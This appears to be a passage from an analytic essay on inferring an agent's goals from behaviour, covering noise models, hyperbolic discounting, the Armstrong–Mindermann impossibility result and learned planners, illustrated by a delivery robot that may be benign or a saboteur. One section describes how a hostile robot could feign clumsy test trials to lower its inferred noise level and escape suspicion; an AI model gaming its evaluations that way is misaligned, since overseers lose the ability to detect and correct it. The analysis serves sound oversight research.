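The actor must predict its own next action to compute the second line. A *naive* actor predicts that it will choose as its present self would, still discounting later rewards from today. A *sophisticated* actor knows that it will reset d to 0 when it acts, because it will treat that moment as the present.

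Suppose a doughnut shop is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a moment later, while a vegetarian café is worth 2 on arrival and another 4 a moment later. The shop is three steps away. The café is five steps away, and the path to it runs past the shop. With k = 1, the view from the start is

shop: 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70

café: 2/6 + 4/7 = 0.90

so the naive actor sets off for the café. At the shop door the comparison becomes 6 − 4/2 = 4 against 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.67, and it goes in. The sophisticated actor foresees this. If a path one step longer avoids the shop, the café is still worth 2/7 + 4/8 = 0.79 by that path, which beats the shop's 0.70, so it takes the long way round.

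An observer who sees someone head for the café and end up with a doughnut doesn't know any of these numbers. Evans and colleagues therefore treat a hypothesis as a complete description of a person: how much they value each place, what they believe about which places are open, whether they discount naively, in a sophisticated way or not at all, how strongly they discount, and how noisy their choices are. The program gives every combination on a grid an equal prior, computes the likelihood of the path under each one, and adds up the probability of the combinations that share a given preference. For the doughnut path, the result is that the person is either very noisy or naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnut shop, or they would not have set out for it, but not so much more that they could have resisted the doughnut.

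In the first of three comparisons with people, 120 participants knew that the actor had accurate information, and they had seen it go to the café twice. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the naive path and 40 for the sophisticated one. Preferences and false beliefs, such as the belief that a closed noodle shop was open, now ranked above temptation. The model's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as people's for both paths.

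The third comparison tested a structured model of mistakes against simply counting choices. Fifty people saw an actor choose the doughnut chain twice and the café once, taking the long way round on the café trip. Under a model without temptation, the actor prefers doughnuts and the café trip is noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that the actor preferred the café, and 54% of people agreed. That 54% has a margin of 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split, but it does show that many people were not just counting visits.

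### Separate noise for the plan and for its execution

Structure can also mean keeping two kinds of noise apart. *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, which describes a robot that learns household tasks from one to three demonstrations, uses one inverse temperature for the choice of plan and another for carrying it out:

P(movement | goal) = Σ over plans of P(movement | plan; β_execution) × P(plan | goal; β_plan)

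A demonstrator can then carry out a good plan clumsily or a bad plan precisely. The first factor compares the observed movement with other ways of carrying out the same plan. The second compares the plan with others that would have met the same goal, and is higher for plans with many low-effort ways to succeed than for plans that need one lucky movement.

The warehouse robot could hit the boxes in either way. Suppose an observer trusts the robot's planning but not its wheels, and so sets β_plan high and β_execution low. Poor execution can then explain the damage if the robot swerves into the boxes while on the detour. But it can't explain why the robot would choose to drive down an aisle with a centimetre to spare on each side. A robot that cared about the boxes should have rejected that plan, since nearly every way of carrying it out ends in a collision. A model with a single β would have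 to use it for both kinds of mistake.

On simulated object-placement tasks, the robot in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for a system that relied on a vision-language model's own judgement. This result is good evidence for scoring goals with a planner, but the comparison did not test two noise levels against one. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) moves back towards a compromise, keeping the limited search of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and adding Boltzmann noise to the actions.

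### What these mistakes look like when they do damage

These experiments tested goal inference with gems, words and doughnuts. None involved injury or asked anyone to blame an actor for harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also included a set of attacks on computer servers, but all 20 possible goals were attacks, so an observer could not conclude that the actor was innocent. The results therefore don't apply directly to judging harmful acts.

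| Mistake | How a benign robot breaks the boxes | Trace it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Goal confusion | It clears the wrong aisle | Competent work on the wrong target, then a switch to the right one |
| Short-sighted plan | It enters the aisle, finds that it can't turn, and pushes through | A confident approach, late backtracking, a delayed or damaged parcel |
| Slip | A wheel skids | One sudden departure from the path, put right at the next step |
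| Temptation | It sets out on the detour and gives it up when the short cut comes into view | A plan dropped at the same kind of spot each time |

Damage to the actor's own goal is perhaps the most useful of these traces. The agent that wasted its key gained nothing, and people saw the act as a mistake. A robot that crushes its own parcel along with its neighbour's boxes is hard to explain as a competent saboteur, unless it valued the sabotage more than the parcel.

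People correct their mistakes often enough that a failure to do so is informative. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. In 144 completed games, players made 136 slips and corrected 134 of them. They recovered from 916 of 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal, and gave up 11 of 15 mistaken beliefs about the rules. If people nearly always correct their slips, an actor who carries on after the first crunch of cardboard probably did not slip. The true rates are probably lower, since Liu and colleagues counted only games that players finished. They could also draw on the players' spoken thoughts, and they warn that actions alone are ambiguous.

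The right prior also depends on the kind of actor. In 119 successful games played by language models, Liu and colleagues found only seven slips but 593 mistaken conclusions about the rules, 451 of which the models later corrected. The second count is high partly because language models write down their conclusions, where researchers can check them. Even so, a slip is a poor first guess for explaining a software agent's mistake.

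One method does address harm directly. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close an agent comes to being as good as possible at causing the harm:

intention quotient = (P(harm) − lowest possible P(harm)) / (highest possible P(harm) − lowest possible P(harm))

If the most careful robot would hit the boxes 10% of the time, the one most determined to hit them 90%, and the observed robot 30%, the quotient is (30 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.25, which suggests an accident. When the highest and lowest figures are close together, the robot had little influence over the outcome and the test is inconclusive. For doubtful cases, Cano Córdoba and colleagues vary the scene, for example by making a pedestrian visible earlier, and measure again. In a case study, the method distinguished intentional traffic collisions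 from accidental ones. However, it requires access to the agent's policy and doesn't model specific mistakes. A robot that drives into the boxes every time because its map is out of date would score close to 1, as if it had meant to hit them.

Even correctly identifying an actor's intent would not settle how much to blame them. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes a model by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which judgements of wrongness depend on what the actor believed and wanted, and blame also depends on what the actor caused. Wu and colleagues measured responsibility, but the actors in their experiments never made mistakes. The claim that people forgive harms by working out which mistake caused them combines two separate sets of findings, and these experiments did not test it as a whole.

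### Whether a long enough list of mistakes excuses everything

An observer who can choose among confused goals, short searches, slips and temptations may seem able to find an innocent story for any act. Bayes' rule makes such stories cost something. The probability that a benign robot takes the aisle is

P(aisle | benign) = Σ over mistakes of P(mistake | benign) × P(aisle | benign, mistake)

with "no mistake" as one of the entries. Suppose benign robots make a mistake of some kind on 10% of trips and otherwise never take the aisle. The sum then cannot exceed 0.1, however many kinds of mistake the observer lists, because a longer list only divides the same 10% more finely. If hostile robots always take the aisle, one collision puts the probability of hostility at 34% or higher.

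Vague excuses are less convincing, because a malfunction that could have produced anything makes any particular outcome unlikely. Suppose the 10% is the chance of an unspecified malfunction after which each of 100 paths is equally likely. The robot enters the aisle, hits a stack, backs up and hits it again. A benign robot does exactly this with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If hostile robots do it 20% of the time, the probability that the robot is hostile rises from 5% to 91%.

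The same penalty explains why temptation scored below false belief in the second comparison by Evans and colleagues. Naive discounting produces the doughnut path only if the café is better than the shop by just the right amount, and most combinations of values predict some other path. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* applies the principle to goals. Suppose someone carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. The goal "put the mug on the coaster" permits this movement, but very few of the movements it permits keep the mug upright, so a goal that also includes keeping it upright is a better explanation.

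Allowing for more possible mistakes need not make the inference less accurate. Cundy and Filan repeated their taxi test, telling the observer only that the driver had up to three habitual destinations among 16 squares. After five trips, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, out of about 6.7 million candidates, while the plain Boltzmann observer gave it less than 0.03. The practical difficulty was computing time, because the number of possible explanations grows exponentially with the number of habits.

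These safeguards are weaker against an excuse tailored to the harm. "Its map showed this aisle, and only this aisle, as empty" predicts the collision perfectly, so it incurs no penalty for spreading probability over other outcomes. Only a low prior can make it less plausible, and nobody has measured how often maps go wrong in exactly that way. An observer who picks the prior after seeing the damage can set it as high as they like.

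The improbability of a lasting mistake also counts only once, however many collisions the mistake causes. If 2% of benign robots have a map that sends them down the aisle every time, and hostile robots always go there too, the probability of hostility is 72% after one collision and still 72% after a hundred. This is correct if the assumptions hold, and it avoids the noise model's triple counting. It also means that more collisions cannot help the observer distinguish a robot with a common fault from a saboteur who copies it. To do better, the observer needs to know how common the fault is. Data could supply that figure, but only from cases in which someone already knew what the actor wanted, and the sceptics have a theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an actor wants.

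## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who knows exactly what an actor would do in every situation still can't work out what the actor wants. This is because any goal fits the behaviour if the observer is free to choose which mistakes to attribute to the actor.

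The proof splits the actor into a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains everything about how well or badly the actor pursues its goals. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 is a planner, and so is a perfect optimiser with an out-of-date map. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only policies without randomness, for convenience. They call a pair (p, R) *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that an actor with that planner and reward function would behave as observed.

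The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, though it does rule out planners that could never produce π.

In Bayesian terms, a compatible pair gives the observed policy a likelihood of 1 and an incompatible pair gives it 0. Hence

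P(p, R | π) = P(p, R) / [sum of P(p′, R′) over all compatible pairs]

and the odds between any two compatible pairs stay where the observer first put them. This is why further collisions left the probability of hostility unchanged in the earlier example of a common map fault. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case can establish what ought to be.

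### Why more observation does not help

More data can resolve other ambiguities in goal inference. Amin and Singh studied an observer who can choose the environments in which it watches a perfect optimiser. In the warehouse, the observer could gradually lengthen the detour until the robot switched to the aisle, which would show how much extra driving the boxes are worth to it. If the observer can choose any environment, a small number of such experiments is enough to recover the reward function except for its units and zero point, which do not affect behaviour. This does not work for an actor that is indifferent to everything, because it may behave like an actor with any goal.

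That method works because the observer knows that the actor is a perfect optimiser. If the observer doesn't know this, we can treat all the possible warehouse layouts as one large environment, and the theorem still applies. Armstrong and Mindermann also make the generous assumption that the observer knows the whole policy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives limits even on predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour.

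The ambiguity can be expensive for anyone who acts on an inferred goal. The *regret* of a policy is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy π one follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × [max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)]

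To see why, let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and let M be the size of that gap. A policy that scores in the lower half of the gap falls at least M/2 short of the best policy under R. A policy that scores in the upper half falls at least M/2 short of the best policy under −R, which reverses the ranking.

Suppose a second machine is meant to help the delivery robot achieve its goal. It can push the boxes into the robot's path, clear them away or do nothing. If the robot's goal is to break the boxes, these options are worth 1, −1 and 0. If its goal is to keep them intact, they are worth −1, 1 and 0. The worst error scores 2 less than the best option, and doing nothing scores 1 less under either goal. These are worst-case losses over all goals, and someone with good reason to think most robots are benign can expect to do better.

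### Three simple explanations of the broken boxes

The usual remedy for a result of this kind is to prefer simple explanations. This preference might rule out planners that seem contrived, such as one that returns the same fixed policy for every goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured. An observer who uses it as a prior typically halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program.

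The remedy fails for a reason that takes two steps. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes one short instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

Anyone who has the policy can build certain pairs from it by adding a few short instructions. These pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such pairs, which they call degenerate, and each implies a judgement about the robot.

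| Planner | Reward function | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It has no goal and merely behaves this way |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | Everything it did, harm included, was intended |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | It failed at everything it wanted |

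None of the verdicts in the table allows for an accident in the ordinary sense, which is a lapse by an actor that mostly gets what it wants. A robot without a goal can't make mistakes, a robot that wanted every movement it made has made none, and the unluckiest robot made a mistake with every movement.

Some researchers would take the "no goal" verdict more seriously than that. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attributing a goal shows only how well a formal model fits the system. It also raises the problem of distinguishing a goal from a more detailed one. The verdict that everything was intended is the extreme case, where the goal is so detailed that it lists every action.

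*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a Boltzmann planner can rationalise any policy that gives every action some probability, and warns that the inferred reward need not be the agent's own. If a robot takes the aisle on 90% of its trips, an observer who assumes β = 1 will infer that it values the aisle above the detour by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. This figure is well defined and reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it isn't what the robot wants if the robot was following an old map.

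### Competent malice and inverted benevolence

An observer could simply ban the three degenerate pairs by name. It is harder to ban a pair that looks like a sensible explanation with its signs reversed. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so whenever (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it equally well. The flipped pair costs only two extra minus signs, which leaves its complexity about the same.

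For example, suppose a competent, malicious robot values the aisle at +1 and the detour at 0, and always chooses the option it values more. Its flipped twin is benevolent and values the aisle at −1 and the detour at 0, because it would hate to break the boxes, but it always chooses the option it values less. Both drive into the boxes on every trip, and both would follow the boxes to another aisle if someone moved them.

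A perfectly inverted person is hard to imagine, but a single dropped minus sign in a robot's software could produce an inverted robot, and its makers would rightly call the damage an accident. The Boltzmann observer rules out this possibility by assuming that β is positive. That assumption cannot be checked from behaviour. Only the product of β and Q enters the formula, so a negative β with reversed rewards gives the same probabilities as a positive β with the original rewards.

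### Where the argument is open to challenge

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is the single symbol "0" and every rival takes millions of symbols. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as negating a function or finding the largest item in a list, have short programs. Every widely used programming language meets this condition, so the concession barely weakens the claim about the degenerate pairs.

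It matters more for the flipped pair. If negation added ten bits to one explanation, a prior that halves with each bit would make that explanation 1,024 times less probable, even though the two would still count as comparably complex. But the extra bits could fall on either the inverted robot or the malicious one. In a language where "take the largest" and "take the smallest" have programs of equal length, the two explanations could be equally probable.

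The second challenge concerns the claim that sensible explanations are complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. One of their arguments uses the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. A full account of someone's planner would have to state how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and that people change their minds about them, so any particular account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. People have also long looked for a simple method of reading goals off behaviour without finding one.

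*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of an actor with two goals that sometimes conflict and no fixed way of trading one off against the other. Although this actor is fully rational, it looks noisy when forced to choose, and the noise level appears to depend on the options. A robot that sometimes drives through the boxes could be making mistakes, or it could have conflicting goals of speed and care.

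These arguments show that a sensible explanation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, which may also be very long. If people have something like goals and a process for pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might include both. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other. Much the same argument as the one for the conjecture would also count against physics, where one can replace the laws and starting conditions with a list of everything that happens.

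So I doubt that Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that simplicity favours the degenerate explanations. Their weaker conclusion, that simplicity can't be relied on to pick out the right explanation, still holds. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, the flipped pair and the degenerate pairs built from it are only a few bits longer. The problem also matters less in physics, because a physicist who only wants predictions can get equally good ones from a strange split between laws and starting conditions. Someone who has to decide whether harm was accidental or intended needs to separate mistakes from goals correctly.

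Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the explanation that the robot wants exactly what it does. That explanation seems to require working out the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer program can avoid the repetition if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow an explanation that treats the robot as having no goals in half of the situations and as wanting everything it does in the other half.

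### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The observer can't get these from observation alone. The earlier warehouse calculations rely on many such assumptions, including the 5% prior for hostility and the assumption that a benign robot makes a mistake on at most 10% of trips.

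People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. The maze films described earlier, in which most participants noticed the agent's mistakes, fit this inference well. Agreement doesn't make the assumptions true, since two observers from the same culture might just as easily share a prejudice.

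The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* relates the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one treats something as having beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. In the essay, one attributes preferences to people to find out what they want and satisfy it. Unlike Dennett's stance, this one can't be judged by its predictions, since every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour.

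*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about an actor that is still finding out what it likes, such as someone trying different kinds of film. Suppose the observer assumes only that the actor learns to do well, so that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, where the same choice recurs, the observer can then find the best action by guessing that the actor's latest choice is its favourite. But no method can reliably recover how much the actor values each option, however long the observer watches. If a robot collides with the boxes a few times and then settles on the detour, the observer would learn that it prefers the detour, but not how much it minds the collisions.

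If the observer instead assumes that the actor's choices approach a Boltzmann policy with a known β, the frequencies of the choices reveal the values once the observer fixes a zero point. The frequencies reveal less when actions have later consequences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that the behaviour of such a planner fixes the reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. The actor in effect gains the potential when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so adding a potential doesn't change its choices. A potential can, however, move a reward from the collision to the moment just after it. The observer then can't tell whether the robot was aiming for the crash or for the clear aisle beyond it.

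Another way to add information is to look inside the actor. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. If she wants money, she has probably worked out from the cards that she is likely to win. But she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it computes her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but they would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. This method is becoming practical with some AI systems, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses agents' behaviour against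 their internal beliefs as well as the facts.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the theorem and ask how little they can assume and still get around it. They want to learn the planner from behaviour, without listing possible biases in advance. They always assume that the actor plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the flipped pair, so they add one of two further assumptions.

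One option is to assume that the observer knows what the actor wanted in some of the tasks. The program uses those tasks to train a neural network as a model of the actor's planner, adjusting the network until it turns the known rewards into the observed behaviour. For the remaining tasks, the program holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network's output matches what the actor did. The other option is to assume that the actor is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect optimiser, and the program then adjusts the network and the unknown rewards together.

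Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated actors in small grid worlds, each with seven squares carrying a reward or a penalty. One actor was optimal, two discounted the future hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one could see only nearby rewards, and two over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The researchers scored each inferred goal by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

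| What the observer assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The actor is optimal | 67.0% |
| The actor is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The actor is close to optimal, and the planner is learned | 86.4% |
| Some rewards are known, and the planner is learned | 89.5% |

Learning the planner therefore improved scores by about 7 to 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption. But all four methods used a neural network that only approximates planning, which lowered their scores. With an optimal actor, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation assumed an optimal actor, yet it also beat the planner learned from known rewards for all five biased actors without noise, though it did very badly with some of the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need a mixture of learning and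 built-in knowledge about human biases.

Their most relevant result for the theorem came when they removed the assumption that the actor is close to optimal. When the planner and the rewards started from scratch, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72% of the optimal actor's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. An observer who checked only predictions would therefore have preferred it, even though it had found a compatible pair, or something close to one, with a nearly useless goal.

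The two assumptions lead to different explanations of harm. If a robot breaks boxes on every trip, an observer who assumes that the robot's planner is near-optimal will lean towards concluding that it wants to break them. The other explanation, that the robot wants to protect the boxes but its planner picks the worst actions for that goal, requires a planner as far from optimal as possible. An observer who assumes that the rewards for some tasks are known can discover that robots of this model have such a reversed planner, provided it has seen them do those tasks.

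### Learning goals without a planner

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also use known rewards but do not learn a planner. They train a network on many examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind it, so that the network learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour. They chose this approach partly because explicit models of behaviour can be fragile. They cite work showing that, when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. On the grid worlds of Shah and colleagues, the network came close to the maximum score for every kind of actor, and matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards in every condition.

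They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that was supposed to reach a target but consistently drew circles around the target's mirror image on the other side of the workspace. After training on 1,280 tasks, the method inferred goals well enough for a new policy to score 0.93, where 1 means being at the target and 0 means being no closer than at the start. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.96. Three standard imitation methods, which take the demonstrations at face value, scored below zero. An observer who has seen enough labelled examples of inverted behaviour can therefore interpret it without much difficulty.

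This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the labels contain information that behaviour lacks. The method also requires later actors to come from the same population as those in its training data. Even then, it can't separate two actors that behave identically. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the inferred reward approaches the average reward of all actors that behave in the observed way. In the earlier example, 72% of the robots that always take the aisle are hostile and value it at +1, and the other 28% have a bad map and value it at −2. The method would value the aisle at about +0.16, which is wrong for both groups.

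In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward functions and so already has the labels. For real harms, someone would have to establish what each actor wanted by other means, such as a confession or an inspection of the robot's instructions. Undetected sabotage would either be missing from the data or be labelled as an accident, and the observer would learn to excuse similar behaviour.

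## How the assumed noise level decides between accident and intent

If an observer can't infer everything it needs from behaviour, it has to assume the rest, and nearly every model needs a noise level. To show how much the observer's conclusion depends on that level, the following comparison keeps the 5% prior and the earlier values of the aisle (−2 to a benign robot, +1 to a hostile one) and changes only β.

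| β | Chance a benign robot takes the aisle | Chance a hostile robot takes it | Probability of hostility after one collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| 1 | 12% | 73% | 24% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 88% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.0045% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The probability of hostility passes 50% at a β of about 1.55. An observer who assumes β = 1 will therefore think the collision was probably innocent, while one who assumes β = 2 will suspect sabotage after seeing the same collision. The error-rate model is just as sensitive to the assumed ε. After one collision, the probability of hostility is 91% if ε = 0.01, 50% if ε = 0.1 and 14% if ε = 0.5.

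Nearly all of the change comes from the benign robot. Between β = 0 and β = 5, the hostile robot's chance of taking the aisle only doubles, while the benign robot's falls by a factor of about 11,000. If only noise, and not something like an old map, sends benign robots into the boxes, β = 1 means they hit them about once in eight trips, and β = 5 means they do so about once in 22,000. Choosing β is therefore a factual claim about accident rates, which someone with good accident records could check.

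An observer can also assume too much noise. At β = 0, or at ε = 1, the observer assumes that all robots choose at random, so a collision is no evidence of hostility and the probability of hostility stays at 5% however many boxes get broken. At β = 0.1, each collision multiplies the odds of hostility by only 1.17, and it takes 20 in a row to raise the probability above 50%, compared with two at β = 1. This observer expects even benign robots to hit the boxes on 45% of trips, so a saboteur who hits them on 40% will gradually seem less likely to be hostile.

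### The case for assuming more noise

Ghosal and colleagues found that fitted noise levels did better than the usual default. When no good estimate of β is available, they recommend erring on the low side, which means assuming too much noise. They support this advice with three short propositions.

One of the claims is that if an actor never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate (one that makes the observed behaviour as probable as possible) whatever β the observer assumes. Assuming too much noise would then do no harm. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is not true in general. Suppose the aisle is really worth −2 to a robot, and the observer also considers −6. At β = 1, a detour has a probability of 0.88 if the value is −2 and 0.998 if it is −6, so the maximum-likelihood estimate after a detour is −6. The weaker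 claim that a detour is never evidence of hostility does hold in the warehouse, for any β of zero or more.

Another proposition is that a higher β makes the observer more confident. As β grows, the observer concentrates its belief on the reward functions under which the observed choice was the best available. At β = 0, it keeps its prior.

The last proposition concerns an actor who makes a mistake. A single suboptimal choice makes the likelihood of the true reward function fall exponentially as β rises:

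P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × value given up by the choice)

A benign robot gives up 2 by taking the aisle, so the bound is e^(−2β). Each extra unit of β divides this bound by about 7.4, which is why the benign robot's probabilities shrink so quickly in the table. An observer that overestimates β does worst when a well-meaning actor slips, because it takes the slip as strong evidence of a different goal.

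The simulations used small grid worlds in which the colours of the squares determined the reward. The observer considered 1,000 candidate reward functions. It calibrated β using five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then received five more for an unknown one. When the simulated person was very noisy, assuming β = 1 led to poor inferences, while the fitted β did about as well as the true one. When the person was less noisy than the observer assumed, the mismatch mattered much less.

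The results were more mixed when the simulated people had systematic biases. Fitting β helped if they were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moments of an experience, but not if they were optimists who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. One reason is that the best-fitting β for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on one task was wrong for the next. For extremely short-sighted people, β did carry over, and the Boltzmann model could reproduce their behaviour closely. The observer still failed to identify their goal, because many different reward functions explained that behaviour almost equally well. An observer with a correct model of the bias often did much better.

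Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. They deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery, and fitting β improved the inferences drawn from those demonstrations. People answered the easy comparisons almost perfectly, so fitting β made little difference there. Fitting β helped especially when the program also used it to decide which kind of feedback to ask for next.

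Seven people are too few to show how large these effects usually are, but the difference between the two kinds of feedback suggests that the right noise level depends on the task as well as the actor. For example, an observer may need to model the same robot with a β of 3 on a dry floor and a β of 1 on a wet one.

### Measuring the noise level in the warehouse

The same kind of calibration would work for the delivery robot. Suppose its operator sets up a test aisle and programs the robot to treat a trip down it as worth −2. If the robot takes the aisle on a fraction f of its test trips, the best-fitting noise level is

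β = ½ × log((1 − f) / f)

which gives β = 1 for a fraction of 12% and β = 2 for a fraction of 1.8%.

Accidents are rare, which makes β hard to estimate from test trips. A robot with a true β of 2 has about a 70% chance of completing 20 test trips without a collision. If it does, the formula gives an infinite β, and the observer is again certain of hostility after one collision. The 20 pieces of feedback that Ghosal and colleagues used for calibration are more informative than 20 trips past the aisle, because a demonstration in a grid world contains many choices.

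The observer can average over several values of β instead of choosing one. If it gives equal weight to β = 1, β = 2 and β = 5, for both benign and hostile robots, the probability of hostility after one collision is 50%. About 87% of the benign robot's averaged likelihood comes from β = 1, because a careless robot is much more likely than a careful one to have this accident. Averaging therefore has much the same effect as following the advice to err on the low side.

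Calibrating β for people is harder because the experimenter has to get them to adopt a known goal. Ghosal and colleagues say this has worked in a driving simulator, but they expect it to be difficult in some other settings. When the goal is unknown, they suggest fitting β by averaging over the possible goals, which makes the result depend on the prior over goals.

### When the actor may be an adversary

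The people in the study by Ghosal and colleagues were trying to be understood, and the researchers scored each inference by the regret of acting on it. An observer that assumes a lot of noise stays close to its prior and plans cautiously, which causes little regret if the actor is cooperative. In the warehouse, however, an observer that stays close to its prior believes the robot is 95% likely to be benign and lets it carry on.

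Whether assuming more noise is cautious depends on which error does more harm. Suppose the true β is 1, so the correct probability of hostility after a collision is 24%. If stopping a benign robot carries a loss of 1 and letting a hostile one continue carries a loss of 10, stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability of hostility is above 9%. An observer who assumes too much noise (β = 0.1) estimates 5.8% and lets the robot go, for an expected loss of 2.4, compared with 0.76 for stopping it. If the two losses are swapped, assuming too little noise becomes the worse mistake. An observer who assumes β = 5 stops the robot, for an expected loss of 7.6, compared with 0.24 for letting it go. The advice to assume more noise therefore suits situations in which a false accusation is the worse error, but not necessarily those in which a missed attack would be a disaster.

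An adversary could also tamper with the calibration. If a hostile robot deliberately enters the aisle on 27% of its test trips, as if by mistake, it is assigned a β of 0.5, and its first real collision then raises the probability of hostility to only 11%. However, few operators would put such a clumsy robot to work.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked more generally how wrong an inferred reward can be when the model of the actor is slightly wrong. They first show that if the available actions form a continuous range, then for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is an actor whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this actor by changing the model's action probabilities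 only in narrow bands around the actions that the observer saw. These bands contain all of the observer's evidence, but they are too narrow to change the actor's overall behaviour much.

Hong and colleagues think such an actor is unlikely in practice, because natural biases would not line up with the data in this way. This argument is less reassuring when the actor can choose which actions to show, although a saboteur would need to know a lot about the observer's model to exploit the result.

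Their second result is more hopeful. It assumes that the probabilities of actions respond smoothly to the reward, in a precise sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a change in the reward makes an action less attractive, more of the same change can't make it attractive again. On average over possible data sets,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

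where c measures how strongly log-concave the policies are and the divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Improving the model of the actor then tightens the limit on the error.

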